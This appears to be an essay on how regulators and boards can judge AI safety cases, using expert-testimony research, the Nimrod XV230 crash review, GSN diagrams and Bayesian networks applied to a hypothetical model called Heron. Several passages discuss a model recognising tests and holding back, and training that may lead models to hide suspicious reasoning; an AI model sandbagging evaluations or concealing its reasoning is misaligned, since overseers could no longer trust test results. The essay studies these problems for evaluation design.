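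The opposing expert made jurors distrust expert testimony in general but did not make them better at spotting flawed research. Jurors convicted more often when a prosecution expert appeared, whether or not that expert had discussed the methods. The prosecution expert therefore hurt the defence about as much when its own expert's research was sound as when it was poor. Other studies have found that opposing experts helped jurors slightly when the flaw was a missing control group, but not when it was a confound.

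If a regulator reacts the same way, hearing the critic will lower its trust in Larkfield's tests by about the same amount whether the tests are good or bad. Which side benefits then depends on who has the burden of proof. If the regulator may block Heron only after somebody proves it dangerous, general distrust helps Larkfield, because a regulator that trusts neither expert will be hard to convince. If Larkfield must first prove Heron safe, the same distrust helps the critic, and even an unfair critic could stop a safe product. Proposals to commission an opposing "risk case" need to address this problem.

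People who cannot judge an expert's argument may judge the expert instead. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, a review of bias among jurors, lists an expert's gender, appearance, fee and frequency of testifying among the things that can affect how jurors receive testimony. People can also be swayed just by hearing that someone understands the science. Jones and Haga (2025), in *You Understand, So I Understand*, repeated earlier experiments on this effect with 291 people, then gave 396 people scientific testimony from a mock court hearing. When people learned that an expert understood the science, they thought better of the information and the witness, and gave the information more weight.

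Developers have an advantage here because they know their models best. A developer who says "Our team understands how Heron behaves" could raise a director's confidence without adding any evidence. An impressive title could help a critic in the same way. A regulator can limit this effect by asking both experts to explain the same test result and having its own staff check whether each explanation fits the data.

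### The effect of being hired

Experts in court may disagree partly because of who hired them. Lawyers choose experts who are likely to help, so a difference between the two sides' witnesses does not show that payment changes anyone's opinion. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, removed that choice by assigning experts to sides at random.

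Researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. They all scored the offenders on two standard measures of the risk of reoffending. One requires many judgments about personality, such as whether a person lacks remorse, and the other mostly counts facts such as earlier convictions.

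Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores. On the measure that requires more judgment, the difference was as large as 0.85 standard deviations for some of the files. Differences on the more factual measure were smaller. If the scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.85 standard deviations would mean that a randomly chosen prosecution expert gave a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the side made no difference. Many individual experts may have been unaffected, but a court could not tell which ones.

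The way lawyers select experts adds to the problem. Suppose honest experts' opinions follow a bell curve, and a lawyer talks to three experts and hires the most favourable. On average, the hired expert's opinion will be about 0.85 standard deviations more favourable to the lawyer's side than the average expert's. If both sides do this, their experts will be about 1.7 standard deviations apart on average, twice the largest gap in the experiment, even if neither expert feels any loyalty to a client. A judge who hears only these two experts may think the whole field is deeply divided.

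Murrie and colleagues studied psychologists in a fairly brief engagement, so we can't infer from their results how large the bias is among AI evaluators. It might be smaller in a test with a clear outcome, such as whether Heron reached the patient records, and larger in judgments about whether a model "intended" to deceive, especially if the evaluator, like METR, depended on the company for access. Critics have allegiances too, for example to an organisation that raises money by warning about AI.

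Regulators can prevent some of this bias more easily than courts can, because a court expert who interviews a defendant usually knows which side is paying. An agency could send transcripts of Heron's behaviour to outside graders without saying which company made the model or whether the developer or a critic had asked for the grading. It could mix in transcripts from other models so that the graders could not easily guess.

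### Neutral experts and joint questioning

Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets a judge who distrusts both sides' experts appoint another, but American judges rarely do. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed federal trial judges for their 1993 study *Court-Appointed Experts*, and only about one in five respondents had ever appointed an expert. Many thought that presenting evidence was the parties' job, found out too late that they needed help, or had no easy way to pay an expert.

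When judges did appoint an expert, the outcome almost always agreed with the expert's advice. The experts may have been right, but the judges had sought help because they could not settle the technical question themselves, so they were also badly placed to notice if the expert was wrong. Appointing a neutral expert can remove a client's influence, but the expert can still make mistakes, and the court then relies on one person's view.

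A panel reduces that dependence. In 1996 the federal judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists to advise on thousands of claims that silicone breast implants had caused disease. They reported in 1998 that the evidence did not support a link with the diseases they had examined. Lawyers for both sides could question them. The plaintiffs' lawyers objected to one member's financial dealings with an implant manufacturer, which suggests how hard it is to find experienced specialists with no ties to an industry. An AI regulator would have even more trouble, because a handful of companies employ so many of the people who understand frontier models.

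Australian courts and tribunals have tried concurrent evidence, also known as "hot-tubbing", which keeps both sides' experts. The experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. At the hearing they take the oath and sit together. The judge goes through the disagreements one at a time, and each expert answers on the same point, comments on the other's answer and may question the other. The lawyers then ask their own questions.

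This order of events would help a regulator a lot. In an ordinary hearing, Larkfield's engineer might testify on Monday and the critic on Thursday, and each might talk mainly about the points that suit them. If they answered together, the regulator could ask both whether one hour was long enough, and the engineer could immediately correct any false statement about Heron. The joint report would also show how much they agreed on, which would help counter the general distrust that Levett and Kovera found.

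The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed Australian government decisions on matters such as pensions, evaluated the method in a 2005 report. Most tribunal members who had used it were satisfied, finding the experts easier to compare and the evidence more objective. Peter McClellan, a New South Wales judge who championed the method, has said it can take a fraction of the usual time.

These results are encouraging, but they are mostly the opinions of people who had chosen to use the method. The tribunal did not assign cases to the method at random, and had no independent way to tell whether it led to correct decisions more often. In *Merton and the Hot Tub* (2009), the law professor Gary Edmond argued that enthusiastic reformers relied on an idealised picture of how scientists behave. Sitting side by side does not stop experts from being partisan, and a confident speaker may dominate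 a more careful one. Experts who meet privately may also agree for reasons that the judge never learns. No Australian evaluation has shown that the method makes decision makers more sensitive to the quality of evidence, which is the effect the mock-jury researchers tried to measure.

Two experts sitting together can, however, help a regulator decide what to test next. A jury, by contrast, has to reach a verdict on the evidence the parties bring, and a judge usually cannot order a new experiment. Suppose Heron's critic thinks Heron would succeed in 10 per cent of week-long attacks, while Larkfield's engineer thinks 1 per cent. The regulator could ask both experts to write down their figures and agree on the test conditions, then have an independent team run 50 attempts.

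If Heron never succeeded, that result would be about 117 times as probable if the engineer's figure were right as if the critic's were (0.99<sup>50</sup> / 0.90<sup>50</sup>). If it succeeded five times, the result would be about 1,400 times as probable if the critic's figure were right. Either result would be far stronger evidence than the experts' manner under questioning, provided that the attempts were independent and Heron did not behave differently because it detected the test. Larkfield would also have to give the team access for long enough to run the attempts. The British government, for example, has no legal power to demand such access.

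## The Nimrod safety case and the failure of its reviewers

Giving reviewers access to evidence helps only if they read it. Britain's Ministry of Defence had an independent adviser to check the safety case for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft. The adviser approved the safety case without reading any of the manufacturer's reports. In September 2006, a fire destroyed one of the aircraft. The safety case should have identified the risk of such a fire.

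### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, a fire broke out in the lower fuselage of Nimrod XV230 over Helmand province in Afghanistan, after the aircraft had refuelled in mid-air. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic fire suppression system. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

The Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes. In his report for the UK government, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that fuel had caught fire on a duct that carried very hot air through a small bay in the fuselage. The fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aircraft, explains in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that the fuel could have come out of a valve just forward of the bay, run back along the outside of the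 fuselage and entered through joints and seals.

The authority adds that it is at least as likely as not that nothing on XV230 had failed. In that case, the valve and the duct had worked as designed, the RAF had maintained and flown the aircraft correctly, and an inspector looking for broken parts would not have found the danger. One working part could send fuel towards another that was hot enough to light it, and the purpose of a safety case is to find such problems.

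The manufacturer, BAE Systems, responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This is partly true, because most of the wreckage disappeared and Haddon-Cave could only rank the possible sources of fuel. But he had no doubt about the duct, and the safety case was wrong about it wherever the fuel came from.

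### Who wrote the safety case and who checked it

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. Three organisations worked on the Nimrod's between 2001 and 2005. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the executive summary in which Haddon-Cave criticises all three:

| Organisation | Its job | What Haddon-Cave found |
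|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Wrote the first two phases | Left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many |
| The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, part of the Ministry of Defence | Accepted BAE's work and carried out the third phase | Put a relatively junior person in charge, did not read BAE's reports carefully, and later rated the fatal hazard "Tolerable" |
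| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Independent adviser | Never clarified its role, sent a badly briefed person to the critical meeting, and signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports |

An open hazard was one that BAE had not shown to be under control, and often BAE offered only a vague recommendation for further work. The two percentages overlap because some hazards were both open and unclassified, including H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct.

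At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the customer signed off the "completed" safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, BAE later accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures and apologised for them.

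Nobody at those meetings needed to understand aircraft to ask how many hazards were still open. A company director could ask Larkfield the same question about Heron, and the answer could go on the first page of the safety case. But a percentage alone would be easy to manipulate. If four of its ten hazards were open, Larkfield could add forty trivial ones, close them all and report that only 8 per cent remained open. The first page should therefore name each open hazard and describe the worst harm it could cause.

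A reviewer's signature is evidence only if the reviewer would sometimes have refused to sign. Suppose a careful reviewer signs 90 per cent of sound safety cases and 30 per cent of unsound ones, so that the signature has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of safety. If another reviewer signs everything unread, that signature has a ratio of 1, but someone who sees only the signature can't tell the two reviewers apart. Several approvals don't help if each organisation assumes that another has read the case. METR's reviewers at least described what material they had seen and how thorough their reviews had been, so readers could decide how much weight to give their conclusions.

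Haddon-Cave concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. BAE had already listed the duct as a hazard before the accident, and the remaining task was to finish the analysis and act on it, so this conclusion relies less on hindsight than such conclusions often do.

### How the belief that the Nimrod was safe shaped the analysis

Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. They thought the safety case was just a way to document what they already knew.

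Thirty years without such a fire is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the true rate could still have been as high as about one fire every ten years, by the same rule as for a test with no failures. The manufacturer also added a second hot-air system in about 1979 and permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989, and the RAF used the ageing fleet more heavily from the late 1990s. The early years were therefore weak evidence about the aircraft that crews were flying in 2004. An AI developer that points to a year of safe use has the same problem if it has since given the model new tools.

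The belief that the Nimrod was safe first affected which questions people asked. The team mostly needed documents to support an answer it already had, whereas a team that thought the aircraft might be dangerous would have asked how it could catch fire.

The belief also made reassuring statements seem not worth checking. The Military Aviation Authority lists several that were false:

| What the writers stated | What was true |
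|---|---|
| A system to detect and put out fires protected the area. | The area had no such system. |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines were starting. | It was routinely in use throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning. |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some of it was in poor condition. |
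| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. | By 2006, operational aircraft had about one such leak a fortnight. |

All four errors made the aircraft look safer. This is some evidence of bias, since writers who were only careless should also have exaggerated some dangers. But the authority chose errors that were relevant to the accident, so it probably would have left out any that made the aircraft look more dangerous.

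The engineers who serviced the aircraft would have known about the leaks and were best able to correct these statements, but they never saw them. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, gave full access to it.

People who already believed the aircraft was safe treated an open hazard as unfinished paperwork. This helps to explain how BAE could leave so many hazards open, and why the project team later called H73 tolerable. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". By then the handover meetings had given people another reason to believe the fleet was safe.

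Confirmation bias can therefore affect both the writers and the readers of a safety case, even when they are honest. Writers may look for support for a conclusion they already hold, accept it too easily, and stop looking once they have enough. Readers who expect the same conclusion may skim the document, treat gaps as minor and ask no awkward questions. Bias does not fully explain the Nimrod failure, however. BAE deliberately kept the scale of the open hazards from its customer, so even an unbiased project team would have had to read the reports to discover the hazards.

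### Fallacies in safety arguments

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by William Greenwell and colleagues (2006), organises faults in the reasoning of safety cases into a list for engineers who may have had no training in logic. The fallacies come from general work on logic and a survey of real safety arguments.

One of these fallacies is arguing from ignorance, which treats a failure to find danger as proof that there is none. Larkfield would commit it by writing that Heron cannot attack a hospital because nobody has seen it do so. Another is omitting key evidence, such as the one-hour limit on Heron's tests. A third is relying on too small a sample, as Larkfield does when it compares two groups of twenty students.

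Such a list could help a director who can follow an argument but cannot check the technical work. It would have helped much less where the Nimrod safety case relied on a fire suppression system in one bay. The reasoning was sound, because a working system would have made a fire there less dangerous. But the bay had no such system, and only someone who checked the aircraft or its drawings could have known.

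Judging the reasoning is also hard, even for specialists. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) points out that safety arguments rarely amount to proof, and that there is no generally agreed way to assess those that don't. ("Assurance case" is a broader term that also covers arguments about security and other properties.) He says evaluators have trouble working out how doubt about one part of an argument affects the whole, and countering their own confirmation bias.

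### Shorter documents and a new name

Haddon-Cave thought that military safety cases in general had created a culture of "paper safety". He listed twelve common faults. Many documents gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and were too long and obscure, partly because consultants wanted to justify their invoices. Auditors checked that people had followed the process but not whether the argument was any good. He warned that large argument diagrams could impress people without informing them.

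Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints a few years earlier, at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. One witness, a former railway inspector, said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but change how people wrote them. He said they should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". "Home-grown" meant that the armed services or their regulator would write them, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the equipment. Each type of aircraft would have one concise document, backed by a single register of risks. He also proposed renaming the safety case a "risk case", to remind everyone that its purpose was to manage risk and not to assume safety.

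Involving maintainers is probably the most useful of these changes, because they could have corrected at least three of the four false statements. A shorter document would have helped them find the errors, but short documents can also leave out open hazards. Readers who didn't know the aircraft would have been just as likely to believe the false statement about the fire suppression system in a shorter document.

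The name "risk case" may change less than Haddon-Cave hoped. He proposed to define a risk case as "reasonable confirmation" that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, so a writer can still set out to confirm that they are. Anthropic calls its documents risk reports, but each claim in the misalignment section of its August report supports the conclusion that the risk is low.

The Military Aviation Authority still uses the term "safety case" and still defines it as a compelling case that a system is safe. In its manual, the authority warns about the failings of the Nimrod's safety case and repeats Haddon-Cave's list of faults. It also admits that "all too often" military safety cases are only stores of evidence, with nothing connecting the evidence to the claim. This is the authority's impression rather than a measurement, but it suggests that the faults persisted after the review.

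### Whether arguing for safety causes bias

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected in 2011 that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Engineers already want to believe that they have built something safe, so safety specialists are more useful when they try to show that it is dangerous.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a similar worry about frontier models. He thinks writing a safety case would put researchers in the mindset of arguing that a model is safe, and that they would do better to collect evidence about the risks. He also worries that people are building tests that could support a safety case if the results were good but wouldn't change anyone's actions if they were bad.

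Leveson's explanation fits the Nimrod case well, but the case doesn't prove it. The team that wrote the safety case believed the aircraft was safe before it started writing, and might have found few dangers even if the ministry had asked only for a list of them. Researchers could separate the two explanations by planting faults in Heron's test logs, giving the same logs to a group of engineers, and randomly assigning half of them to write a safety case and half to give the strongest reasons to think Heron is dangerous. They could then count how many of the faults each half reported.

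Sujan et al. (2016) note that Leveson was also among the critics who found little evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory tool. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins ask which research methods could provide such evidence.

Writing a safety case can also draw attention to dangers. Joshua Clymer, who helped bring safety cases into AI safety research, says that thinking about them improved his understanding of the risks. He gives the example of a fault too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear once millions of people use a model. Someone who has to justify the step from "we saw no failures" to "there will be no failures" may notice this problem when someone who only reports test results does not. But one researcher's experience is weak evidence, and Clymer was looking for gaps in the argument, which a team with a launch date might not do as carefully.

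### Recording doubts

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) try to keep the benefits of an explicit argument while reducing the bias. They tell developers to search vigorously for defeaters while building the case, and to record each one and how they resolved it. Their method, Assurance 2.0, also allows counter-cases, which are arguments that a claim is false.

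Some doubts will remain. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to estimate how likely each is to matter and how much harm it could do, decide deliberately whether to accept the risk, and record that decision. The evaluators finish with a "sentencing statement" that describes their understanding of the system, their assessment of the case and their decision. Part of Larkfield's record for Heron might look like this:

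| Doubt | What Larkfield did | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Staff stopped each attack after an hour. | It let ten more attacks run for a week. None succeeded. | Partly answered. If Heron's chance of success were 20 per cent, all ten would still fail about one time in ten. |
| Heron may recognise the test and hold back. | Nothing yet. | Open |
| Attackers may have better hacking tools than the ones in the test. | It judged that these would make little difference. | Accepted by the head of safety, with reasons |

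A director could learn more from this table than from a page of successful tests. The table would also show some bias, because a reader could see that Larkfield had dealt with the easy doubts and postponed the hard one. Larkfield could still leave out a doubt it did not want to discuss, so someone outside the company should be able to add rows.

BAE's hazard list was already a record of this kind, and it included H73. It failed because an open entry did not stop anyone from approving the work. Bloomfield and Rushby want a stricter standard, under which evaluators approve a system only when confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. A board could apply a simpler version by refusing to approve a release while any doubt about a catastrophic harm is marked open.

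### Risk cases and the timing of AI safety cases

Clymer and colleagues (2024) suggested that reviewers of an AI safety case should review a risk case alongside it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that safety authorities, including the Ministry of Defence, have already considered and rejected risk cases. They add that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them.

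Haddon-Cave's risk case was a renamed and improved safety case, with one document and one team, whereas the AI proposal of the same name has a second document that argues the opposite. The ministry's decision not to adopt Haddon-Cave's version is therefore little evidence against the AI version. A stronger reason for caution is that opposing experts in the experiments made jurors more distrustful but no better at spotting flawed research. A risk case for Heron would be more useful if its writers had to identify particular rows in Larkfield's record, say what was wrong with them and propose a test that could settle the matter.

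Feakins and colleagues have a stronger argument about timing. They complain that most AI researchers treat a safety case as a justification for releasing a finished model, whereas engineers in older industries start one at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, so tests in which it does not fail are only part of the argument that it is safe.

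A late safety case is also less likely to change anything. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, used the phrase "apologetic safety case" for one written after the design is final. If the people writing it find a serious problem, a redesign may be too expensive, so they look for reasons why the problem is acceptable. The Nimrod's safety case came more than thirty years after the first aircraft entered service.

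AI developers face this problem when they train a model. Anthropic, for example, found only after training its models that the process might have pushed them to hide suspicious reasoning. If a team had written down before training that the safety argument would depend on honest reasoning, it could have protected that reasoning. Afterwards, the team can only estimate the damage or train again.

However, starting early may not be enough for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a safety case can only describe reasons for safety that already exist in a system's design, and they warn that machine learning systems may lack the structure to provide such reasons. While an aircraft engineer can point to the wall between a fuel pipe and a hot duct, Heron's developer can describe how it trained the model but cannot yet point to the part that prevents an attack.

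Feakins and colleagues reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so his criticism applies to "paper safety" and not to the method. This fairly describes what safety engineers recommend. But Greenblatt predicted how people would behave, and the Nimrod's safety case came from an industry that already had experience with the method. His objection would be much weaker if developers published early drafts showing that a safety case had led them to change a model or delay a release.

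### Training people to resist confirmation bias

A different approach is to make writers and reviewers less biased. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*. The analysts estimate the likelihood and impact of threats such as floods, pandemics and nuclear accidents for the government of an unnamed European country, work that resembles the review of a safety case.

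The researchers recruited 71 analysts, who gave 56 valid sets of responses. That was more than half of all the country's national risk analysts. For comparison, the researchers also recruited 118 master's students in risk-related subjects. Everyone answered questions about how they would test a hypothesis. Some questions were about national risks and others were about unrelated matters. An answer scored 1 if it showed confirmation bias and 0 otherwise.

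The participants then had about forty minutes of training. They heard an explanation of common biases and worked through a business exercise about whether to enter a car race. The exercise was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Afterwards they answered questions again.

Both groups showed less confirmation bias after the training. The effect size, called partial eta squared, was 0.109:

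partial eta squared = variation due to training / (variation due to training + unexplained variation)

Training accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation that the other factors in the analysis did not explain, which does not mean that bias fell by 11 per cent. By a common rule of thumb, 6 per cent is a medium effect and 14 per cent a large one. Bias remained common even after training, with average scores above 0.35 for the analysts and above 0.45 for the students.

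The analysts were less biased than the students from the start, even on questions unrelated to national risk. The researchers had expected them to have an advantage only in their own field. Training helped both groups about equally, which suggests that even experienced reviewers could benefit from it.

Everyone in the experiment received the training, so some of the improvement may have come just from answering similar questions twice. The people with the highest scores before the training also improved most, which could be partly chance, because an unusually bad score tends to be followed by a more typical one. The questions were also much simpler than a real safety case. The result is encouraging for such a short and cheap session, but it does not show that trained reviewers would find more faults in a developer's argument.

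The researchers also measured the bias blind spot, people's tendency to think they are less biased than others. Both groups had it before and after training, though it shrank slightly. People's scores for it had no detectable relationship with how much confirmation bias they showed. A regulator should ask which reports a reviewer has read and which claims they have tried to disprove, rather than whether they are objective.

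## Experiments with diagrams of arguments

Engineers still draw safety arguments as diagrams, despite Haddon-Cave's warning about large ones, because seeing which evidence supports which claim should help a reviewer notice gaps. Researchers have tested parts of this idea, but mostly on the people who build the diagrams. No published experiment appears to have given non-experts the same safety argument in prose and as a diagram and measured which version helped them tell a strong argument from a weak one.

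### Goal Structuring Notation

GSN, the most common way to draw a safety argument, came from the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineers' association, maintains the rules. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six elements:

| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, written as a sentence |
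| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the goals below support the goal above |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to a piece of evidence |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | A definition, or the conditions under which a claim applies |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the writer deliberately leaves unsupported |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for choosing a claim or a strategy |

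A line with a solid arrowhead means "supported by", and one with a hollow arrowhead means "in the context of". Loops are not allowed, so a claim can't support itself, even indirectly. An assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the goal or strategy it is attached to. A hollow diamond marks a goal that the writer has not yet developed. People who opened the document would have found it hard to overlook diamonds under the Nimrod's open hazards, but others would not have seen them.

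A writer who draws two goals beneath a third asserts that if the lower two are true, the upper one is too. SCSC warns that drawing an argument does not make it true, and leaves readers to decide whether to believe it. It says the notation's key benefit is better comprehension, but cites no experiment for this. The readers it mentions are developers, engineers, assessors and certifiers. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) says the meaning of such diagrams remains "largely informal". An arrow shows that one claim supports another, but not how strongly.

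### One argument in three forms

Suppose Larkfield argues that its model Heron cannot attack a hospital by itself, and has added a second test to the fifty attempts on a copied hospital network. In prose, the argument might read:

> Heron cannot carry out a crippling attack on a hospital's computers by itself. In fifty attempts on a copy of a hospital network, it never reached the patient records. It also failed a standard set of difficult hacking exercises. We have no reason to think Heron was holding back.

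This is easy to follow, but the last sentence sounds like a polite reassurance when the whole argument depends on it. Here is the same argument in GSN, with indentation in place of lines:

- Goal 1: Heron cannot carry out a crippling attack on a hospital's computers by itself.
  - Context: Heron as Larkfield sells it through its chat service.
  - Assumption: Heron does not hold back in tests.
  - Strategy: Argue from a test of a whole attack and a test of the separate skills.
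    - Goal 2: Heron cannot break through a realistic hospital network.
      - Solution: Logs of the fifty attempts.
    - Goal 3: Heron lacks the hacking skills that such an attack needs.
      - Solution: Results of the hacking exercises.

A reader can now see that both tests depend on the assumption and that Larkfield offers nothing to support it. But the evidence is harder to judge than in the prose version, because under the GSN rules the text in a solution is a noun phrase that makes no claim. The circle for the first test therefore contains only a label, and a director would have to open the logs to learn that Larkfield stopped each attempt after an hour. The diagram also doesn't show how much the conclusion would change if the assumption were false.

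A Bayesian network can show this. It is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and each arrow for a direct influence. Each node has a table of probabilities, and software applies Bayes' theorem to the whole network. Larkfield's network needs four nodes: whether Heron is capable of the attack, whether it would hold back in tests, and the results of the two tests. Arrows run from each of the first two nodes to both results.

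Suppose Larkfield's experts start with a 20 per cent chance that Heron is capable, and a 10 per cent chance that it would hold back if it were. A capable Heron that tried its best would still fail each test one time in ten. An incapable one, or one that held back, would always fail. Among 10,000 imagined models like Heron:

| | Models | Fail both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Incapable | 8,000 | 8,000 |
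| Capable, holding back | 200 | 200 |
| Capable, trying its best | 1,800 | 18 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,218 |

Of the 8,218 models that fail both tests, 218 are capable, so the chance that Heron is capable falls from 20 per cent to 2.7 per cent. If Larkfield wrongly treated the two tests as independent, it would calculate 0.9 per cent. More tests of the same kind could not bring the true figure below 2.4 per cent, because the 200 models that hold back would fail all of them. If the chance of holding back were 50 per cent, the chance that Heron is capable would be 11 per cent after two failed tests.

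The network therefore shows how much the result depends on the assumption, but not where the numbers came from. Nobody has measured how often a capable model would hold back, and a director who sees "2.7 per cent" on a slide can't tell whether the 10 per cent it depends on came from a study or a guess. The network also leaves out the context, so the director might apply the figure to a version of Heron with more powerful tools.

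Ordinary engineering has hidden links of this kind too. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) describes a safety case that was finished when somebody found that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment, but a tree diagram has no links between evidence on different branches.

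They propose labelling each piece of evidence with details such as who produced it, who approved it and when. To test this, they labelled the evidence in an example safety case for a train control system, which had 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence. A program flagged an approver who had approved a 29-page report in under three hours. She had approved almost all the verification reports, and casting doubt on her approvals reduced confidence in the top claim by 68 per cent. The exact figure matters little because this was a demonstration, but a board can see the danger of one person approving nearly everything without any engineering knowledge. Larkfield could easily put such information on the first page.

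### Stories and Wigmore's charts

Jurors usually have to organise evidence without a diagram. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors build a story about what happened and choose the verdict that fits it best. According to OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011), people in one of their experiments remembered more of the statements that fitted the story behind their verdict. They were also more likely to falsely remember seeing statements that they could infer from that story.

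In a second experiment, Pennington and Hastie varied the order of the evidence from a murder trial. They presented each side's evidence either in the order of events, so that it formed a story, or witness by witness, much as at the trial. When the prosecution's evidence was in story order and the defence's was in witness order, 78 per cent of participants voted guilty. When the orders were swapped, 31 per cent did. Only the order had changed, so the difference came from how easily participants could turn the evidence into a story.

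A safety case can give its developer the same advantage. The developer explains in sequence how it trained the model, tested it and fixed the problems it found, while the doubts often come later as a separate list, as they do in the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. A critic could reply with a story in which a criminal leaves Heron running over a long weekend and a hospital loses its records, which might persuade a board even if the critic's evidence was weak. A regulator could at least ask both sides to present their evidence in the same form.

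GSN doesn't show events in order, which might weaken this effect. But it also doesn't show how an accident would happen, which readers may need to know. The danger to the Nimrod, for example, came from a sequence of events in which fuel overflowed and eventually reached a hot duct. A diagram with a separate branch for each part of the aircraft could easily leave out this sequence.

The timing of judgments also affects how people reason. Pennington and Hastie later found that people who judged a case once, at the end, reasoned from a story, whereas those who judged after each block of evidence adjusted their view step by step. Directors could therefore write down their view after each branch of a safety case, which might make them less dependent on a good story. But people who judge step by step tend to give too much weight to whatever they read last.

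In 1913, long before GSN, the American law professor John Henry Wigmore published a method for charting all the evidence in a case, because he wanted lawyers to organise evidence more deliberately. The lawyer numbered every item, drew testimony as squares and circumstantial evidence as circles, and joined each item to the fact it tended to prove. Other symbols marked evidence that explained away or corroborated an item, and how strongly the lawyer believed each step. Wigmore cautioned that a chart could show what its maker believed and why, but not what they should believe.

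Few lawyers adopted Wigmore's charts, which took a lot of work and used many unfamiliar symbols. Legal scholars revived them decades later, and in 1996 Joseph Kadane and David Schum combined them with probabilities to analyse the evidence against Sacco and Vanzetti, two anarchists whom a Massachusetts jury had convicted of murder in 1921. The charts could show the doubts and the strength of each step, which the six basic elements of GSN leave out, but they were harder to read, especially for anyone who had not drawn them.

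### What researchers have tested

*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reported an experiment on whether the notation for a safety argument affects the argument's structure. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) cited it as "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) leads to confirmation bias, which Leveson worried about in safety cases generally. This concern is about the people who write safety cases, and their diagrams might still help a reader find the weak points.

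In interviews, 19 practitioners who had worked on real assurance cases said they mostly gained confidence through peer review, deliberate searches for defeaters, and checklists. They preferred judgments in words to calculated numbers, and worried that formal methods for assessing confidence meant extra work, came with poor guidance and gave subjective results. Their preferences don't show which method finds the most faults, but a regulator that demanded a number from every developer could expect resistance from the engineers who had to produce it.

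Better evidence comes from a programme for intelligence analysts, who also have to explain uncertain conclusions to people who cannot check them. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body, ran the programme, called CREATE, to develop software to help groups of analysts reason. IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation (CREATE)* lists the main contractors as George Mason, Monash, Melbourne and Syracuse universities. IARPA tested their four systems itself, but so many volunteers dropped out, whichever system they used, that the test ended early without usable data.

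Monash's system, BARD, guides people through building a Bayesian network and writing a report based on it. *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (2020) describes a trial with 59 members of the public. Half used BARD alone, and the others had a word processor and general advice on reasoning with probabilities. The trial measured the difference with Glass's delta:

Glass's delta = (average score with the tool − average score without it) / standard deviation without it

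The delta was 0.85, which means that the average BARD user did better than about 80 per cent of the comparison group, if that group's scores followed a bell curve. On questions that asked directly for a probability, BARD users scored 48 per cent and the others 20 per cent, a delta of 1.62. BARD users had three and a half hours of initial training, two hours more than the others.

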